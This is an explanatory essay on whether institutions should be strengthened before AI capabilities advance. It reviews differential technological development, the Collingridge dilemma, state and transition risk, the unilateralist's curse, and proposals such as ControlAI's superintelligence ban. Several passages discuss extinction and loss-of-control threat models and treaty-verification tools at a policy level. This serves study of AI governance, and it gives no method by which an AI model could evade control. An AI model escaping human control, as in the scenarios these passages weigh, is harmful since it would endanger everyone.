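# Should Institutions Be Repaired Before AI Capabilities Advance?

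## What the question asks

The question is whether institutions should be repaired before AI capabilities advance. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. Many people who worry about AI think today's governments, regulators and companies would manage far more capable systems badly. They disagree about what to do next, because repair takes time, AI development continues in the meantime, and AI might itself help with the repair.

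A foundation or government ministry with a fixed sum to spend on lowering the risk from AI could pay to slow development down, through treaty negotiations, inspectors and the legal work behind a licensing regime, so that regulators have time to hire staff and learn the subject. Or it could pay engineers to build AI applications that might make regulators better at their jobs, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and programs that help rival parties find a deal. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that one team can often speed up a useful application by itself, while delaying a dangerous one may take consensus. Partly for that reason, Forethought recommends that around 30% of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse in humanity's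 prospects) concentrate on the useful applications now.

Ease of starting is only one part of the comparison between building tools for institutions and pausing AI. One team can build a tool alone, but an agency must be willing to use it, and a pause that requires many parties to agree could change far more if it held. Splitting the money between the two doesn't settle the question either, because useful AI applications depend heavily on general AI progress. A pause strict enough to matter might therefore hold back the tools as well.

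### Institutions and their quality

An institution, in the sense used here, is a lasting set of rules and organisations through which people decide and act together, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court or a company's governance. Institutional quality is how well an institution learns what is true, decides in the interest of those it serves, carries out its decisions and corrects its mistakes. That definition contains four functions:

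- Learning: finding out what is happening and what may happen next. A regulator that hears of a dangerous capability only after a company has released the system has failed at this.
- Deciding: turning what people know and want into a choice that serves those the institution exists for. Legislators may understand a risk perfectly well and still vote with the firms that fund their campaigns. That is a case of capture, the turning of an institution or a tool to the private ends of those who control it.
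- Acting: carrying the decision out, with enough staff, money and legal power to do so.
- Correcting: noticing that a decision was wrong and reversing it before the damage is done.

The closest match to this scheme in writing on technology policy is *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that divides the conditions for managing a risk into knowledge and control. Knowledge covers what the risks are, which activities affect them and how. Control combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. It helps to split control further into deciding and acting, since a parliament can pass a sound law that no agency has the staff to enforce. Forethought, writing about tools, gives a similar sequence in which people have to identify a challenge, coordinate on a strategy and then implement it.

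Success at one function is weak evidence of success at the others. A forecasting system may greatly improve what an agency's staff know without changing the agency's budget, legal powers or reluctance to withdraw a bad rule.

### Two claims that often run together

The case for repairing institutions first usually contains a causal claim and a strategic one. The causal claim is that the quality of institutions will largely determine whether advanced AI turns out well or badly. The strategic claim is that people should therefore repair institutions first and hold back AI capabilities in the meantime.

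Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) illustrates the causal claim with a thought experiment. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had developed technology very rapidly and were close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but not as much as ours have improved since then. They would have had less understanding and worse political structures and social norms than we do, and Tomasik concludes that they would have made worse decisions.

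The example is persuasive for a delay of centuries but less so for one of five years. It also depends on Tomasik's view that history has moved almost steadily towards better institutions. He acknowledges the counterargument that conditions may be fairly good now, and that a long wait could bring something worse, such as another cold war.

A reader can accept the causal claim entirely and still reject the strategic one. Suppose two countries are developing the same AI system, one with a careful regulator and one with a careless regulator, and the danger depends only on which country finishes first. In this invented example, the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful country finishes first and 40% if the careless one does. The careless country currently has a 20% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. The careful country then stops work for some years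 to improve its regulator, which halves its own risk to 5% but raises its rival's chance of finishing first to 60%. The overall risk is now 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40%, or 26%. The stop made the world more dangerous, even though the danger depended entirely on institutions and the repair worked. It would have reduced the overall risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first had stayed below about 31%.

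Tomasik called this problem "selective reflectiveness". If the people pursuing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else slows down to think, cautious people are less likely to get there first. But he guessed that, between the United States and China, this effect was small compared with the harm of faster technological progress worldwide. He argued that most non-military technology crosses borders, and that slower American military research would ease the pressure on other countries. He last revised the essay in 2015, and the second argument holds only while the United States leads in military research.

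The strategic claim also requires that institutions can be repaired in the time a delay can provide, that waiting does less harm than it prevents, and that the repair does not depend on the AI systems being delayed. A person can favor delay without accepting the causal claim, since someone who thinks the outcome depends only on engineering may still want to give engineers more time.

### Where the idea comes from

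People were arguing about the order of technological progress long before current AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban probably cannot stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He called this policy differential technological development, which means reducing risk by trying to have protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

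Each side in the present dispute can find its starting point within a few paragraphs of that paper. Bostrom considered peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper good in almost all scenarios. He also wanted vigorous work on information technology and on enhancing human intelligence, because these could make people collectively smarter and regulation easier to enforce. And he thought it desirable to get superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it would help with other risks. For example, it "could advise us on policy".

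Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, found the focus on technology too narrow. To them, a good outcome from AI also seemed to depend on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first such system. They therefore recommended "differential intellectual progress", which Convergence Analysis, in a history of these terms, describes as putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of the risk-increasing kind. For AI, this meant that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities, but it did not include improving governments.

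In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik extended the term "differential intellectual progress" to include philosophical reflection, social science, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation. He argued that the world needs to become more peaceful, democratic and enlightened before it takes risks that could do permanent harm. This wider meaning has largely lasted. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes differential intellectual progress as improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before making further rapid technological progress, which is close to the strategic claim.

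The same essay contains an early version of the opposite programme. Tomasik passed on suggestions from the researcher Carl Shulman for improving how governments think, including forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts". He was lukewarm about them, noting that they would indirectly speed up technology and might accelerate arms races if militaries used them.

Part of the later argument is about what counts as a technology. On a narrow definition, differential technological development excludes changes to political institutions, so Convergence Analysis proposed the broader label "differential progress" to include them. According to an EA Forum reference entry, Bostrom himself later used "technology" to cover methods, ideologies and the design of institutions. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also saw merit in this broader usage when introducing an academic paper on the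 concept. If they are right, a new voting procedure and an AI system that summarises citizens' opinions are both protective technologies, and the dispute is only about which to build first. Tools and institutions are still worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. Engineers can finish a tool in months and find that nobody adopts it, while a reform often requires people to give up rules that benefit them.

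By 2025 AI systems had become useful enough to change the discussion. Forethought wrote that a targeted effort to speed up particular AI applications would have seemed a stretch five years earlier but had since become realistic. Because AI was progressing so fast, speeding up a risk-reducing capability by even a few months might make it available before the danger it is meant to address. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) begins by conceding that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI progress, and describes tools that might help: software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, forecasts on demand, quick facilitation for groups in disagreement, and confidential monitoring that would let rivals trust an agreement. The sketches show what someone might build, but leave open whether a ministry or a court would work better with these tools.

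### The dilemma of control

Anyone who wants regulators to be ready in advance faces the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer when people understand it least. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early on, a technology's harms have not appeared, so nobody knows enough to justify controlling it. Later the harms are plain, but change has become expensive and slow, and the companies, workers and customers who rely on the technology will defend it. In terms of the four functions, learning comes late, and by then deciding and acting have become harder.

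Regulation of new technology has sometimes worked, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that it never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety policy and finds a good deal of success. Civil aviation became very safe. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power generation fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators did catch up, although they usually started late. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

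But these successes had favourable conditions. Some of the technologies were new but did harm through familiar physical processes, such as smoke from combustion. With others, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised designs, and engineers could build in layers of protection. The same article lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled worst: those that have newly identified causes, depend heavily on how people and governments respond, or come from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI resembles these risks much more than it resembles coal smoke. Catching up late is also good enough only where the harm builds gradually and people can undo it.

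Collingridge wanted societies to make decisions corrigible rather than wait for perfect foresight. A decision is corrigible if people can find an error in it and fix it without ruinous cost. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. Collingridge's advice is the main reason to list correcting as a separate function. A regulator that cannot foresee what AI will do might still manage it tolerably, as long as the regulator can change course quickly and no early mistake is final.

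Both sides can cite the dilemma. It supports acting early, before vested interests form around a technology. It also weakens any plan to finish the repairs first, because regulators preparing for systems that do not yet exist must guess which repairs they will need.

### State risk and transition risk

How much harm delay does depends on the kind of danger the world faces while it waits. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. A transition risk, also called a step risk, is one the world takes once, when it moves to a new condition, in this case one with far more capable AI. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since without any effort to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029.

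If a state risk has the same probability *r* every year, the chance that it occurs within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ. At 0.2% a year, the chance is about 2% over ten years and 9.5% over fifty. Because the total risk grows with time, there is a reason to leave the dangerous state quickly. A transition risk does not grow with the length of the wait in this way, and according to the EA Forum entry there is no general presumption for or against postponing the transition. Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord, said that state risks need to be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible.

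AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, but the world faces both kinds of risk at once, so there is a trade-off. Suppose that AI development today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that all other dangers together carry 0.2% a year. Waiting one more year then lowers the total risk only if people use that year to cut the 10% by at least about 0.18 percentage points. If the other dangers carry 1% a year, they have to cut it by about 0.9 points. The calculation leaves out everything except catastrophe, including the lives that better medicine might save, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Waiting makes the transition safer only through what people learn, build or reform in the meantime. Institutions also affect the risk of waiting, since the other dangers include wars and badly handled pandemics.

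### Three positions

The institutions-first position is that governments and companies should slow or stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) until institutions can manage it. The tools-first position is that people should move early to build AI applications that improve reasoning, coordination and governance, and use them to strengthen institutions. The third position is that developers should continue without waiting for institutional repair, because waiting would do more harm than good.

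The camps are closer in places than these labels suggest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present a podcast discussion of "Plan A", a slowdown based on an agreement between the United States and China. Even under that plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. On the tools-first side, Forethought hopes that coordination tools will help people "go slow enough with AI development" to be confident that it is safe. Bostrom (2026) offers the sharpest contrast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He reasons from the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die if nothing changes. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations could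 accept every step of his model and still choose to wait.

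## How the order of technologies can change risk

People need differential technology development only if they can't reliably prevent dangerous technologies altogether. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that they can. Its technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, moving research money around can bring one capability forward, but the neglected ones will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

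In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg offers some historical support for Bostrom's conjecture. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. These examples are all successes, so they can't show that every idea will eventually be realised. Bostrom himself says the conjecture could fail if a capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if nobody ever built a feasible technology.

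Order matters even if the conjecture is true. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that protection should ideally come before the danger, and that if it can't, a shorter gap is better because other countermeasures or luck may prevent disaster in the meantime. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2% chance of disaster in each year that people lack protection from it. A ten-year gap then carries a total risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and a six-year gap about 11%. Developing the protection four years earlier reduces the risk as much as delaying the dangerous technology by four years, so the strategy can work without stopping any technology.

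Bostrom accepts that differential development is not enough by itself where protection is much harder to build than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even after both technologies mature. He adds that timing also matters because it determines what sort of society receives an invention. If societies are gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, the riskiest ones should come later. This argument is close to the institutions-first position, and it depends on the same steady improvement that Tomasik assumed.

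Sandberg asks what would have happened if vaccines or antibiotics had come before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why they had to come later, since Chinese sources document smallpox inoculation in 1549 and the practice may be centuries older. He thinks having them earlier would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. But this assumes that the people who carried the diseases across the Atlantic would also have carried the remedies and given them to the people they were conquering.

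People cannot change the order of two technologies when one depends on the other, as telescopes depended on clear glass. Where two technologies develop slowly and independently, Sandberg thinks their order is largely a matter of chance, and some workable ideas sit unused for a long time until someone invests in them. Most AI tools for institutions do not develop independently in this way, because they run on general-purpose models and cannot arrive before those models do.

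### Three kinds of safe-making technology

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a proposal for research policy. Efforts to make innovation responsible had mostly dealt with one technology at a time. Sandbrink and colleagues suggested looking at a whole portfolio, identifying which technologies reduce the risks of others, and changing their relative timing accordingly. This requires anticipating what a technology will do and affecting when it arrives, and they found both "sometimes viable". They first presented the idea as a principle, but by the end of 2023 they described it slightly more modestly, as one lens for generating options that would then need a broader assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the original name.

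A safe-making technology lowers the risk from another technology, and it can do so by modifying it, defending against it or replacing it.

*Safety technologies* modify the dangerous technology. Permissive action links, for example, are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their proper use for many years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety technologies often do very little when added late. He also counts tools for checking compliance with an agreement as safety technologies.

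*Defensive technologies* reduce the harm from a dangerous technology without changing the technology itself. Sandberg's examples are seat belts, crumple zones and airbags in cars. These fit the definition slightly awkwardly, since a crumple zone is part of the car. A vaccine that works against a whole class of viruses, including any that a laboratory might make more infectious, fits better.

*Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. Solar power is also the best evidence that people can deliberately speed up a protective technology. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power advanced through persistent research and growing sales. The price of a solar module has fallen by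 about 20% with every doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of its original level (0.8¹⁰). Early customers therefore made solar power affordable to everyone else sooner.

Smaller pushes can also work. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that after widely reported accidents with medical imaging machines, manufacturers substantially increased their inventive effort on radiation safety relative to other qualities, such as image sharpness. Accidents prompted this shift, however, so a strategy of building protection in advance needs another source of motivation.

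Technologies that protect some people can also endanger others. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the Sandbrink paper, gives the examples of large cars, which shift danger onto the occupants of small ones, and flood barriers that worsen erosion nearby. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies twelve trade-offs between one risk and another for solar energy, and twelve for electric vehicles. A technology can still be protective overall despite such effects, but someone has to weigh the risks it reduces against those it adds.

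### Quantum-safe encryption

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is the clearest case of protection built in advance. Sandberg writes that fully developed quantum computers will be able to crack nearly all current encryption. The main threat is to public-key encryption, which lets two strangers set up a secret channel over an open network. Banks, governments and ordinary websites all rely on it. Sandberg says the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to deploy resistant systems before quantum computers become powerful enough to break the current ones.

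Post-quantum cryptography is an unusually good case for developing a defence before the threat arrives. The danger follows from a defining feature of quantum computers, so mathematicians could describe the attack long before anyone could carry it out. The defence runs on ordinary computers, so it does not have to wait for quantum ones. It replaces one component in existing systems. Everyone agrees that its purpose is to keep information secret, and hardly anyone has to give up anything they value to adopt it.

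Even here, inventing the new encryption is only the first step. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted files today and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. If a hospital must keep its records private for twenty years and needs eight years to change its systems, the new encryption has to be ready twenty-eight years before such a computer exists. Engineers may finish the encryption well before then, and the hospital may still adopt it too late to protect its records. Better mathematics would not fix this delay, which is a failure of acting, one of the four functions of institutions.

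### Why one willing funder can be enough

When any member of a group can take an action alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and that person is often wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces this problem with the story of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released rabbits into the Australian countryside in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they became the country's most reviled pest.

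In this model, each of *N* unselfish people wants to go ahead with a project only if it benefits everyone. Each estimates the project's value as its true value *V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability of wrongly approving a harmful project is 1 − *F*(−*V*) for one person and 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ for at least one of the *N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1, one person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

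The same arithmetic makes a beneficial project very likely to go ahead. If the project has a value of +1, each person wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, so the chance that all five reject it is 0.16⁵, or about one in ten thousand. Sandberg considers this an argument for speeding up protective technologies, since even if most funders are wrong about a project, one who is right can still pay for it.

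The situation is reversed again when a project needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one party can then block it, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. If all five people have to approve the project worth +1, it goes ahead only 0.84⁵ of the time, or 42%. Slowing a technology down often needs this kind of unanimous consent. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes Sandbrink and colleagues as saying that delay may be difficult unless one actor, or a few who coordinate, leads the field.

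Critics have raised two objections to the curse, and the first also weakens the blessing. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the model assumes people are naive. A thoughtful person would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that everyone else's refusal is evidence against the project. In the post's example, fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and someone with a favourable impression should act with a probability of only about 15%. But if funders behaved like this, a good project would find no backer about 18% of the time, which would almost never happen with naive funders. They would do much better to talk to each other and vote. The second objection, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that the historical record does not support discouraging people from acting alone. The post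 says Bostrom and colleagues concede this.

A larger difficulty is that the blessing holds only if the project is beneficial. If a tool sold as protective mainly makes AI systems more capable, the curse applies in full, because one over-enthusiastic funder is enough to do the damage. Real funders also read the same reports and attend the same conferences, so their errors are less independent than in the model, and five of them may all overlook the same good idea.

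### When the strategy works

Sandberg ends his analysis with a list of conditions that favour differential technology development. In brief:

- People can judge the technology's effects correctly, which is easier when those effects are mostly direct.
- There are several independent evaluators, so that at least one is likely to support a good project.
- Extra effort speeds the technology up. Simple, neglected and unglamorous technologies are promising here.
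- Research policy can influence it, since grants cannot produce everything.
- It actually reduces the risk in question, ideally by a simple causal route, and can spread to wherever people need it.
- It can itself be made safe.

Several of these come from the older question of when technology can solve a social problem at all. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them by comparing vaccination with the teaching of reading. First, the technology should embody most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Second, the ways to tell whether it works should be fairly uncontroversial. Third, research should improve an existing standardised technical core, which vaccine researchers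 have had for more than two centuries. Reading instruction has no such core. No method has stayed dominant, and Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective, even over a century.

Vaccines may make the rules look better than they are. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls vaccines an exception rather than an exemplar because researchers get extraordinarily clear feedback on whether people are protected. Few problems in government provide feedback that clear.

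*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, shows that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory behind him and no technical core to improve. The paper still recommends the rules as a way to screen out poor routes. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a function combines the scores into a measure of promise. The function must weight the rules equally, never fall when a score rises, and give zero if any score is zero. Multiplying the scores meets these requirements, but it would have given Volta's battery a zero, so a low score is better read as a warning that success is unlikely than as proof that a project will fail. Sarewitz advises treating projects that break the rules as long-term research with a significant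 chance of failure, and saying so when asking for funding.

### Three AI tools against the conditions

The table compares three tools in this dispute on the three rules for technological fixes and on two of Sandberg's conditions that those rules leave out. A deliberation tool summarises people's views and drafts statements they might all accept. A forecasting tool gives probabilities for future events. A verification tool lets the parties to an AI treaty check that the others are keeping it, for instance by monitoring what large data centres are doing.

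| Condition | Deliberation tool | Forecasting tool | Verification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause and effect | Weakly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Agreed measure of success | Not met | Met for clear questions | Mostly met |
| Existing technical core | Mostly met | Met | Partly met |
| One willing party is enough | Met | Met | Met for building, not for use |
| Can be made safe | Uncertain | Mostly met | Uncertain |

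An AI treaty may fail because each side suspects the other of cheating. A tool that detects cheating acts directly on that cause, though it can't punish violators or make anyone sign. A forecasting tool acts directly on ignorance about the future, but the harm usually comes from what officials decide, and they can ignore a forecast. The deliberation tool is the least directly connected to the problem it is meant to solve. A good summary may resolve a disagreement that comes from misunderstanding, but it doesn't remove the cause when people disagree because a policy would hurt one group and benefit another.

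**Measures of success.** Forecasting best meets this condition. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. People with opposing politics can therefore agree on which forecaster did better. The score is much less useful for rare catastrophes, the events that matter most here, because there are few outcomes to count. Inspectors can test a verification tool by planting violations and counting how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, although real violators will try harder to avoid detection than colleagues in a test.

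Deliberation has no such measure. Agreement is easy to count, but a group can agree on something false or unfair to people outside the group. Other candidates are participants' satisfaction, changes of opinion and the quality of the final decision, but a tool may raise one while lowering another. This is the condition that deliberation tools most clearly fail, and a reason to be careful with any single figure for how well they work.

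Language models already summarise text and estimate probabilities, so the deliberation and forecasting tools can both build on existing abilities. Who takes part in a deliberation, who writes the question and what happens to the result are less settled. For verification, arms inspectors have long used seals, cameras and satellite images, but checking what a computer chip has been calculating without exposing the owner's secrets needs newer methods.

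A single foundation can pay for any of the three tools, but they differ in how many parties must agree to use them. One city can try the deliberation tool, and one ministry can try the forecasts. A verification tool works only if rival governments all let it in, and any of them can refuse. This makes the tool that acts most directly on its problem the most exposed to the spoiler's version of the curse. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, met a related difficulty within a single government because the people who had to use them resented them.

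Tools for deliberation, verification and forecasting carry safety risks of their own. Whoever runs a deliberation tool could quietly steer it by choosing which views to merge and which to leave out. A verification tool might leak the secrets of the sites it inspects. Good forecasts help both aggressors and defenders plan, though a wrong or misused forecast is fairly easy to notice afterwards. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence, but it is harder to see how a forecast could be limited in this way than a physical device such as a lock.

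Judged by these conditions, the forecasting tool is the safest choice for a funder who wants to see progress soon. The verification tool is riskier to fund but would remove more danger if governments accepted it. The case for the deliberation tool has to rest on experiments, since the general rules give little reason to expect it to succeed.

### The problem of general-purpose technology

All of this assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies are protective, and often they can't. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge.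 Sandberg accepts that the strategy is less likely to work for them because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. AI is a general-purpose technology, so this objection counts directly against using the strategy for AI.

He answers that prediction is generally unreliable but good enough in some cases. It is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, such as the energy of a nuclear reaction, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. He writes that one could foresee the use of language models for scams and disinformation just by imagining more capable versions of existing text systems. He also thinks that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often disagree less about what would make it safer. The first version of *Differential technology development* added that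 the approach may still help late in a harmful technology's spread, so a funder need not foresee everything at the start.

Some AI spending changes the order in which technologies arrive more than other AI spending does. Methods for checking whether an AI system is safe have a fairly definite purpose, and most people who fear advanced AI want them sooner. A forecasting tool for ministries also has a definite purpose, but much of its quality comes from the general model inside it. Funding better questions, careful scoring and staff who can use the results speeds up the tool relative to AI as a whole. Funding the training of a more capable model, in the hope that it will also forecast better, speeds up both, so their order hardly changes.

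People who favour differential technology development can still disagree about which technologies should come first. Sandberg reports a version of Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence early, in which safe AI is the protective technology and should come before advanced nanotechnology. Someone who wants a long pause can share the principle but disagree about which danger is nearer and whether anyone can make the AI safe in time.

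## The case for repairing institutions first

People who hold the institutions-first position mostly express it in speeches, essays and draft laws. Put together, and in their own words where possible, their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI multiplies the power of whoever directs it. Senator Bernie Sanders warned against letting a few technology billionaires "make decisions that will reshape our economy, our democracy", in a statement that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
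2. Present institutions direct power badly. Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes", as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.
3. Some errors are permanent. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik compared developing technology too early to playing with fire that "could cause potentially permanent harm to the rest of humanity's future".
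4. Capabilities should therefore wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare".

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Even President Donald Trump, who opposes international controls on AI, said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The first two steps alone would justify ordinary regulation, even if it came late. The third step is the reason for waiting, because a regulator cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone or cannot be reversed.

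The conclusion also depends on someone being able to slow AI development, and on institutions improving during the delay. Advocates have different institutions in mind. Some want existing ones to become wiser, some want to create new ones before development continues, and some fear that AI will remove the reasons institutions serve people.

### Wisdom before technology

Tomasik accepts that a richer world will probably be more reflective. But he asks how much wisdom the world will have when it reaches a given level of technology, and whether it would have more if it got there slowly. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

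If advanced AI arrives when the world economy is four times its present size, that will take about 47 years at 3% annual growth and about 24 years at 6%. Slower growth would therefore give institutions about twice as long to improve, which helps if they improve mainly with time, through experience, argument and generational turnover, but not if they improve mainly with wealth. Tomasik leans towards time, but he reports evidence for wealth from Carl Shulman, who noted that prosperity and rising incomes go with stable democracy and peace. Slow growth could even bring AI sooner if it caused wars that set off an AI arms race.

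He is more confident that a race is bad for almost everyone. A team that must win will build whatever can win, even if the result is much worse than the team would like, and it will ignore what other teams want. With more time, people with conflicting values could bargain over how AI should work, and all of them could expect a better outcome.

Tomasik mostly proposes improving what already exists, through broader education and a more cosmopolitan public debate, for example, though he also suggests new international political structures for cooperation on AI. These remedies are slow and diffuse, and he guessed that direct work on AI did more good per dollar than encouraging reflection in general. His argument is therefore more useful for judging which kinds of progress to welcome than for deciding what a government should do next year.

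### New institutions as a condition

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is much more specific. Its starting point is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that building such AI would put humanity at risk of extinction. The plan has three phases:

- **Safety:** countries immediately create institutions, laws and policies strict enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
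- **Stability:** international institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project.
- **Flourishing:** researchers develop the science needed to build transformative AI under human control, including reliable ways to measure intelligence.

ControlAI had already proposed some of the mechanisms. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments from AI companies inappropriate and insufficient. They recommended a multinational consortium under democratic oversight, a global cap on the computing power used to train any one AI system, and safety evaluations to keep the risks of critical experiments below an acceptable level.

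Existing governments would have to create all of this. ControlAI accepts that, and its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and persuading them to take a position. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* presents this as a way to strengthen democratic institutions rather than concentrate power. But the plan relies on the same legislatures that the second step of the argument describes as unprepared. A poorly informed parliament might still manage to prohibit something, since that takes less skill than supervising it. But keeping an international agreement in force for 20 years is much harder than passing one law.

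The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

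*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll of Americans conducted by the institute itself. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, a figure that counts undecided respondents as opponents.

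Neither of the Statement's conditions mentions institutions. Scientists could reach a consensus and the public could agree while regulators still lacked staff and legal power. Governments could also improve greatly without making the technical problem easier. The Statement fits the institutions-first position mainly because it requires public consent, but that requirement leaves open who would measure consent and who would enforce the prohibition.

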